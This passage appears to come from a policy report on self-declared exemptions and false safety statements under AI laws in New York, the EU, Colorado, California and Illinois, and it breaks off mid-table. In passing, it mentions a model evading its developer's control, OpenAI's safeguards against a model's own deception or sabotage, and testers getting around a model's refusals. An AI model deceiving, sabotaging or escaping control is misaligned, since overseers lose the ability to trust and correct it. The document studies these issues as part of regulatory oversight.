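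The researchers then changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

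## What happens when organisations may declare themselves exempt?

The factories in Gujarat had to submit a report whether or not they met the limit, so officials knew which chimneys to measure. When organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, those that think they are exempt usually file nothing. An organisation that is covered but doesn't want to comply can also file nothing, and the two look the same to outsiders.

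The easiest way for an evader to claim an exemption is to file nothing, which takes no effort and carries no risk of a charge for lying. It does not even require a decision, since a manager may file nothing after lawyers have studied the rule closely or without ever having heard of it.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

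The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio and sets no minimum.

The law applies if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, this means the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other evidence.

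Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, a recruiter's reading of the application 35%, and a written test 25%. The law covers the software. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 33% and raises the recruiter's to 42%, the law no longer covers it, provided that nobody uses the score to overrule the recruiter. The software and any bias in it are unchanged. Few employers write such weights down, so a personnel manager could often honestly conclude either that the law applies or that it doesn't.

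According to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), the city first proposed a definition that would have covered most such tools, but then adopted a narrower one. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant part in the decision.

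### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
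| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues decline to estimate how many employers complied, because the roughly 95% with no visible report were not necessarily breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have judged its tool to be outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have sent its notices by email, put its report on an obscure page, or chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

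The number of employers the law covers is missing. The table below shows results for several possible values among the 267 employers with jobs in the city, assuming that the law covered all 14 of them that had reports and that the students missed no reports.

| Employers the law covers | Share of them that published an audit | Share of silent employers breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 0% |
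| 27 | 52% | 5% |
| 67 | 21% | 21% |
| 134 | 10% | 47% |

The students would have found the same 14 reports in every row. Even in the bottom row, a missing report is slightly more common among employers the law doesn't cover than among those it does, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it should make an official a little more confident that the employer is exempt.

Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but an evader would have given the same answer, and nobody checked. One of the other three said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers had given up the tools because of the law. Such employers are not hiding a violation by staying silent,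 just as some union officers refused to sign the anti-communist affidavit on principle and not to hide anything.

There is better evidence that some organisations stayed silent even though the law covered their tools. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. The auditors did not say how common this was across the city.

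A later, longer search found more reports but left the same gap. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, but much of it may fall outside the city's definition, so the two percentages cannot be combined into a compliance rate.

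### Employers that publish attract attention

An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence of possible discrimination. An employer that doesn't publish it risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. If each day counts as one violation, the fines total at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have withheld them, but Wright and colleagues could not prove this. They know of one employer that published ratios below 0.8 and later took the report down, possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

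The employers the city checked had also published audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of the law's enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including flaws in the auditors' independence and methods. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers had identified all 32 as companies with published audits.

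None of the 32, therefore, had claimed an exemption by staying silent. The department checked only organisations that had declared something and relied on complaints to find the rest, but an applicant who has never been told about a tool has no reason to complain about it. Those who did complain might not have got through. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

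The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence carries little weight, since the department had hardly looked at employers that published nothing. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The recommendations it declined included one to look for possible violators that nobody had complained about.

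### Europe's exemption for listed systems

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or school admissions. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must then meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. But Article 6(3) lets the provider decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights.

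The Act, as adopted in 2024, gives four grounds for exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter. It may look for departures from past decisions, for example by flagging a manager whose grades have become unusually harsh, as long as it doesn't replace the human assessment without proper review. Or it may only prepare for an assessment, for example by translating applications. A provider cannot use any of these grounds for a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their performance at work.

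That exception gives providers less discretion than New York gives employers. Software that scores applicants' likely performance is profiling them, however little weight a recruiter gives the score. The European decision also depends on the product's intended purpose, so each provider decides for all its customers.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its assessment before it sells the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. It must also enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to keep the written assessment but drop the registration. *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025) reproduces the draft, in which the Commission reasoned that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden".

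This reasoning assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, and a register would help outsiders check whether they do. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both restored the duty to register, and the amending law of July 2026 keeps it but simplifies what providers must submit, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same law delays the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, 2026), so there is little evidence yet of how providers will use the exemption.

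An early exercise suggests that many providers will be unsure whether their systems are high-risk. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems under a draft of the Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The exemption's final wording came later and may have resolved some of these cases or created new ones. The Commission has since issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If even specialists cannot classify a system, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that a provider knew its classification was wrong.

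### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, to carry out yearly impact assessments and, in some cases, report to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new law drops both duties.

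Deployers will instead make their declarations to the people affected. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must give notice before it uses a covered tool in a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against that person, the deployer must describe the decision in plain language and explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider it. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

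These duties apply only if the tool "materially influences" the decision, and the deployer is the first to judge whether it does. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. An employer that thinks its tool does not meet this test sends no notice, so a rejected applicant who receives none cannot tell whether the employer used no tool, used an exempt one or broke the law.

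The attorney general's draft rules would make the exemption harder to claim. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, both versions published in August would presume material influence unless the deployer rebuts it. The presumption would depend on things an investigator can observe, such as whether the tool screens what the decision-maker sees and whether its output matches the final decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that the presumption would apply when a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. In New York, the same recruiter could say that the ranking mattered less than her own reading of the applications.

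But the presumption helps only once someone investigates. The attorney general has said he will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so a deployer that wrongly thinks itself exempt faces little risk of enforcement, and one that is deliberately evading the law can claim to have made the same mistake. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this promise of leniency does not bind the state. He also wants a narrower presumption.

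Enforcement may start late in any case. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), as of mid-November 2026 the AI company xAI had sued to block the law, and a federal court had suspended enforcement until it ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The deadline for filing that request was 28 days after the adoption of the final rules.

### What would make silence informative?

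A regulator could require every organisation to say whether it is exempt and why, publish a register of claimed exemptions, or check a random sample of organisations that file nothing. All three would place some burden on organisations that really are exempt.

Suppose 10,000 employers in a city publish no audit. Of these, 7,000 use no hiring tool, 1,500 use a tool that is exempt, and 1,500 are evading the law. An employer without a tool can say so in ten minutes. One with an exempt tool needs five hours to establish how its managers use the scores and write down its reasons for claiming the exemption, and another hour to prepare an entry for a public register. An inspection takes an hour of the employer's time if it has no tool and 20 hours if it has one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the burden varies between employers.

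| Remedy | Exempt employers affected | Total time it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration from every employer | 8,500 | about 8,700 hours |
| A public register of exempt tools | 1,500 | 9,000 hours |
| Inspections of 200 employers chosen at random | about 170 | about 740 hours |

An organisation that declares itself exempt and gives reasons, instead of staying silent, makes a statement that can be false. If an employer signs a statement that its software's score counts for less than the recruiter's reading of an applicant's file, an inspector can check this against the hiring records. The claim is hard to believe if the employer rejected every applicant below a certain score and no recruiter opened their files. Signing a reason also makes it harder for the employer to claim later that nobody had considered whether it was exempt. An employer that honestly misread the definition would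 still have a defence, and many could claim that defence if the definition were vague.

Connecticut has adopted a version of this for layoffs. Since October 2026, every employer that carries out a mass layoff requiring notice under federal law has had to tell the state whether its use of AI or other technology contributed to the layoff. Employers must reply even if the answer is no, so the state can compare the replies with the layoff notices and see who has not answered. The burden is small because these employers already file a notice. A city that wanted an answer from every employer would need a complete list of employers and would have to follow up with those that ignored the form, most of which would probably be small firms with no hiring software.

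A public register lets outsiders check declarations without the regulator having to pay them. A rival, a former employee or a customer may know that a tool registered as a formatting aid actually ranks people. Missing entries can also reveal breaches. If every hiring system sold in the EU must be listed in the database as either high-risk or exempt, an unlisted system is in breach. New York City keeps no central collection of audits, so a missing report there means very little. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating one, partly because employers often replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

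Exempt organisations have to reveal what they use and defend their reasoning in public, and some will worry about trade secrets or bad publicity. The burden is lighter in Europe than in the example above, because a provider that has already written its assessment can register a product once for all its customers. That would not work under New York's definition, since the same product can be exempt at one company and covered at another. A provider can also avoid the European register by deciding that its system serves none of the listed purposes, in which case it files nothing and outsiders are left with the original problem.

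Of the three, only **random inspections** directly measure how many silent organisations are evading the law. If inspectors visited 200 of the 10,000 silent employers and found 30 evaders, they could estimate that about 1,500 of the 10,000 (15%) were evading, plus or minus roughly 500. Most exempt employers would never hear from an inspector, but the few in the sample would bear a heavy burden. The city could reduce that burden by paying their costs or by starting with a short questionnaire, as long as it verified some of the answers.

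With 200 inspections a year, an evader would face a 2% chance of discovery. The law's maximum fine for a year of violations is $547,500, so the expected fine is about $11,000. That might persuade an employer to pay for an audit, but not to publish one that could lead to a costly discrimination suit. If employers also had to sign a declaration, the city could add a penalty for a false one, and the same number of inspections would deter more employers from evading the law.

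Inspectors need the power to demand records, but accounts differ on whether New York's inspectors have it. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the comptroller's staff concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. The department has more capacity now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and that the department has set up a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists.

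Legislators can also rely less on organisations' own judgement by basing exemptions on something outsiders can measure. Some laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use the amount of computing power that goes into training.

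## What must AI developers declare, and what does a false statement cost them?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and the three laws share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An employer in New York City can avoid filing by deciding that its hiring software matters less than its recruiters, but an AI company has much less room to argue about its revenue or the size of a training run.

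California's law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places most duties on large developers. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. Developers of both sizes must report serious safety incidents.

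A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

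### The law in December 2026

The table compares the three state laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
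|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Ownership statements from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Fines on model providers from 2 August 2026 |
| Who declares | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models |
| What | Framework, model reports, internal risk summaries, incidents | The same, plus an ownership statement | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Technical documents and answers to official requests, plus serious incidents for the most capable models |
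| To whom | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the state emergency management agency and the attorney general | Mainly the European Commission |
| False-statement rule | No "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, compliance with the framework | The same | The same | No "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a Commission request |
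| Knowledge requirement | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | The same | The same | Intent or negligence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

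The European fine, in Article 101 of the AI Act, is by far the largest. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million. But its false-information rule applies to what a provider tells the Commission in answer to a request, while the state bans also cover what a company tells the public. Article 99 sets a lower maximum, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for giving national authorities misleading information. This fine could apply to a company that misleads them about whether its hiring system is high-risk.

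New York's legislature first passed a law with higher fines in June 2025. It banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents that the law required, according to the National Law Review. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also removed the word "knowingly" and extended the ban to any statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes it, so New York's attorney general will have less to prove than under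 the first version.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts for officials. If the statement contains false information, the state can charge $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct it. The sum is small, but it gives the company a reason to correct the statement quickly.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Each year, a large developer will have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this audit the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor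 can see unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the results. But developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did when 88% of violators received clean reports. SB 315's fines apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report faces no penalty under the Act.

In contrast, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 carries no legal penalties. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that falsely claims to follow it breaks no legally enforceable term. However, the claim could still violate SB 53 if it concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk.

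### What SB 53 forbids

The Supreme Court threw out Bronston's perjury conviction because his evasive answer was true. That defense may not work under SB 53, which bans misleading statements as well as false ones. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, but omits that its testers found a way around the refusals within an hour. The attorney general could argue that the statement is materially misleading, even though every word is accurate.

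A statement is exempt from the ban if the developer both made it in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances" in making it. If an executive sincerely says that a model passed its safety tests without having looked at the results, she acts in good faith, but a court may find her unreasonable. The exception is therefore closer to Britain's "reasonable excuse" rule for company filings than to section 1001, which punishes only deliberate falsehoods. It gives companies a reason to check before they speak. It also protects an honest prediction that turns out wrong, which matters because testers cannot be sure that they have found everything a model can do.

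The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as official documents. But only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking it, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk violates the law but faces no civil penalty under it. The ban also doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, unless the claim also concerns a catastrophe as the law defines one. Nor does the law define a single violation. If a developer repeats one false claim in its framework, a model report and four quarterly summaries, it might owe up to $1 million for one violation or up to $6 million for six.

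A large developer can also be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exception does not cover that violation. A company that honestly misreads its framework may therefore owe a fine for breaching it, but not for telling the public that it complied.

This gives a company that discovers a breach little reason to admit it. Suppose it expects to be fined the maximum of $1 million if it confesses, and $2 million if it denies the breach and is caught, because the false statement would bring a second maximum fine. By Kaminski and Nalepa's formula, the company should confess only if it thinks the chance of being caught is at least 50%. The attorney general could ask for a smaller fine from a company that came forward, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. But SB 53 contains no promise of leniency like the Environmental Protection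 Agency's, so a company cannot count on a smaller fine.

### From perjury to a civil fine

California nearly adopted a criminal penalty. Before he wrote SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol for models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version would have required them to submit the protocols under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

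Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejects this reading. To convict someone of perjury in California, prosecutors must show that he wilfully stated as true something he knew was false. Wiener made the same point in reply to critics: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." A wrong prediction about a model would not have been perjury either. Other critics worried, more plausibly, that an ambitious prosecutor might threaten a company he disliked with a perjury charge.

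Legislators replaced the threat of perjury charges with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings thought this might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare. That may underestimate how the threat affects the person who signs, since an executive who risks prison has a strong personal reason to ask for the evidence before signing, even if prosecution is unlikely. SB 53 does not require anyone to sign a framework or model report personally.

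Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models and to its strict standards even for their most basic uses. He appointed a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of their proposals.

Legislators also softened the new bill before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that, to meet opponents' concerns, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Three business groups still complained that a company might have to pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The final law has no such grace period. It took effect on 1 January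 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025).

Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. It told the committee that the law would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without the law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It did not claim that the fine was large enough to deter lying.

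### Is $1 million enough?

A false statement about safety can be worth far more than $1 million to a large developer, for example by letting it release a model several weeks earlier. Suppose a lie is worth $50 million if undetected and nothing if detected. The company then does better by telling the truth only if the chance of detection is at least the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty, the same formula that Jaag uses for audits. The table shows this minimum chance for the fines that legislators have considered or adopted, assuming the company pays the maximum and loses nothing else.

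| Penalty for an exposed lie | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, and a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 98% |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 94% |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the cut) | 83% |
| $30 million (a later violation under the first RAISE Act) | 63% |
| $600 million (the EU maximum for a company with a $20 billion turnover) | 8% |

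No regulator could hope to detect 98% of lies about the inner workings of an AI company, and 83% is hardly more realistic, so cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million changed little for a lie this valuable. The cut mattered more for less valuable lies. If a false statement is worth $1 million, the old maximum would have deterred it at a detection rate of 9%, whereas the new one requires 50%.

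The fine also becomes smaller relative to revenue as a company grows. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, but 0.005% for one with annual revenue of $20 billion.

Exposure can cost a company much more than the fine. If it would lose $449 million of business on top of a $1 million fine, being caught would cost $450 million, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter lying. At that risk, the fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of lying, while the lost business adds $44.9 million. Customers can also leave after a convincing newspaper story, even if the attorney general could never prove the lie in court.

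### Do liars lose customers and investors?

The best evidence on reputational losses comes from share prices. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. They estimated that the companies' loss of reputation, measured by the fall in their market value, was more than seven times all the legal penalties combined. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, found a similar pattern in Britain, where the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine.

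Armour and colleagues found those losses when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, but not when it had wronged other people. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, reports a similar result for polluters. Their share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties would explain, which left little sign of lost reputation. Many customers keep buying from a company that pollutes somewhere else, even though they would stop if it cheated them.

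An AI company that lies about catastrophic risk can endanger both strangers and its own customers. Most of the people a biological weapon would kill are strangers to the company, like a polluter's victims. But a bank that lets a model work inside its computer systems would have good reason to care if the developer had lied about keeping the model under control. Evidence from other industries therefore suggests that a developer would lose more business by lying about control or cybersecurity than by lying about weapons.

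Nobody can estimate the loss well until a developer has been caught in a serious lie about safety. Multiplying California's fine by nine gives a loss of $9 million, and the company in the example would still need to see an 83% chance of detection. The $9 million is not a forecast, because the ratios come from cases with quite different penalties and customers have no reason to react in proportion to a limit that legislators chose. A loss of $449 million would be less than 0.1% of the value of a company worth $500 billion, so a small change in investors' confidence could produce it. But customers with few good alternatives might stay whatever they learned.

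### Saying less, or saying it vaguely

Some critics of SB 53 worried that companies would respond to its ban on false statements by saying less. A researcher who talks frankly about catastrophic risk in an interview brings her employer little or no profit, but exposes it to a small risk of a fine and a larger risk of an embarrassing investigation. The company's lawyers might tell her to avoid the subject, and the public would then hear less from the people who know most about the danger.

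Research on company accounts gives this worry some support. In 1995, Congress made it harder for shareholders to sue over honest forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology companies then published more forecasts. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) looked at 827 lawsuits over disclosures and found that the companies involved told investors less afterwards. However, shareholders can demand hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $1 million fine should have a weaker effect, and if it is too small to deter liars, it probably doesn't deter many honest people either.

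Supporters reply that large developers cannot stay silent, because the law requires them to publish a framework and the results of their risk assessments, and the penalty for failing to publish can be as high as the penalty for lying. They also point out that the good-faith exception protects a company that publishes an honest judgement after taking reasonable care. These replies are persuasive about official documents, but less so about interviews and blog posts, which no developer has to produce. They also do not apply to smaller frontier developers, which do not have to publish anything about catastrophic risk.

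Requiring developers to address a subject does not prevent vague answers. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. But it sets no standard for the answers, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. A developer could cover a required subject by writing "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release", which an investigator could show to be false, or "we test for biological risks where appropriate", which is almost impossible to disprove.

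The vaguer sentence also protects the company from a fine for failing to follow its framework. SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding, so promising more increases its legal risk. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. Illinois requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies and notice omissions. All three states let developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, although developers must normally explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

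The documents published so far show that developers have become somewhat cautious but have not generally stopped disclosing information. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can therefore make more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short, though falsely claiming to have kept them could still violate the ban on false statements. Its model report for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 200 pages long, compared with about 120 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

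Page counts are weak evidence, because Anthropic published long reports before the law required them and a long report can still leave the most important question unanswered. Counting the specific, checkable commitments in each company's framework before and after January 2026 would be more useful. If the number fell most among companies that California can fine, the critics would have a strong case.

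### Enforcement so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception or sabotage by the model itself before releasing any model at that risk level, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

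OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

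The accusation was mainly that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, which is a different violation from lying about it. But the dispute shows how hard it would be to prove a false statement. If OpenAI had told the public that it complied with its framework, the attorney general would first have had to establish what the framework meant. OpenAI could then have argued that its reading was honest and reasonable. In the *Supervalu* case, the justices asked only what the pharmacy chains had believed about a vague phrase. Under SB 53, the belief must also be reasonable, but a developer that wrote an ambiguous sentence can often find a reasonable reading that suits its interests.

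The critics could base their accusation on OpenAI's own report on the model, which discussed both the risk level and the missing safeguards. A company that had published less would have been harder to accuse, which may lead other developers to write less candid reports. But OpenAI also had a good legal reason to be open, because its disclosure makes it much harder to claim that the company misled anyone.

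California does not appear to have announced a fine under SB 53 for this or any other statement. Members of the public probably cannot sue over violations themselves. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and that California lets only its attorney general seek the civil penalty, although employees there can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. An employee who wins can recover legal fees but, unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, receives no share of any fine.

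From 1 January 2027, two Californian offices must each publish a yearly summary. One summary covers safety incidents reported by developers and the public, and the other covers reports from employees. Neither office has to say how many statements it checked or how many turned out to be false.

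## Can a false AI safety attestation be detected and proved?

To fine a developer for a false safety statement, California's attorney general must discover that the statement is false and then prove it. A single dated file would be enough to prove some statements false, but others are so vague that almost no evidence could contradict them.

### Events, measurements and judgements

Some statements describe a past event, for example "an outside laboratory tested this model before we released it". That statement is false if the laboratory first received the model a week after the release. Somebody at the company nearly always knows whether such a statement is true, just as people know whether they joined an organisation.

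To check a measured result, such as "the model failed in fewer than 5% of cases", an investigator needs the same version of the model, the same test cases and the same marking rules. Even an accurate measurement can mislead. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers an AI system that fails in 15% of cases for 1% of its users and in 2% of cases for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases with a 5% limit would pass this system about 85% of the time, because only about four of the cases would come from the smaller group.

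A statement of judgement gives the developer's opinion, such as "the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low". Suppose a developer puts the risk at 1% a year and the true figure is 20%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99% if the risk is 1% and 80% if it is 20%, so one such year favours the developer's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low, but it would not show that the developer had lied. A prosecutor would need evidence of what the developer's managers believed, or of how little basis they had for the estimate.

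### Making a vague statement checkable

Many developers publish safety statements that nobody could test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. About three-quarters included some safety information, but the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without naming the test, the failures testers saw or the conditions in which safeguards stop working.

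Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, suggest a standard form for a checkable claim. The developer states that the model reliably does a particular thing in a particular context, and a verifier must be able to decide whether that is true from test cases the verifier controls.

The statement "We rigorously tested the model for biological risks before release and consider the remaining risk low" is vague. A checkable version might read, "From 2 to 13 March, Laboratory A tested version 4.1, which we released on 20 March. The laboratory sent the model 500 requests for help with dangerous pathogens, none of which we had seen. The model refused 496. On 1 February we had decided not to release any version that refused fewer than 490."

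| Part of the statement | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
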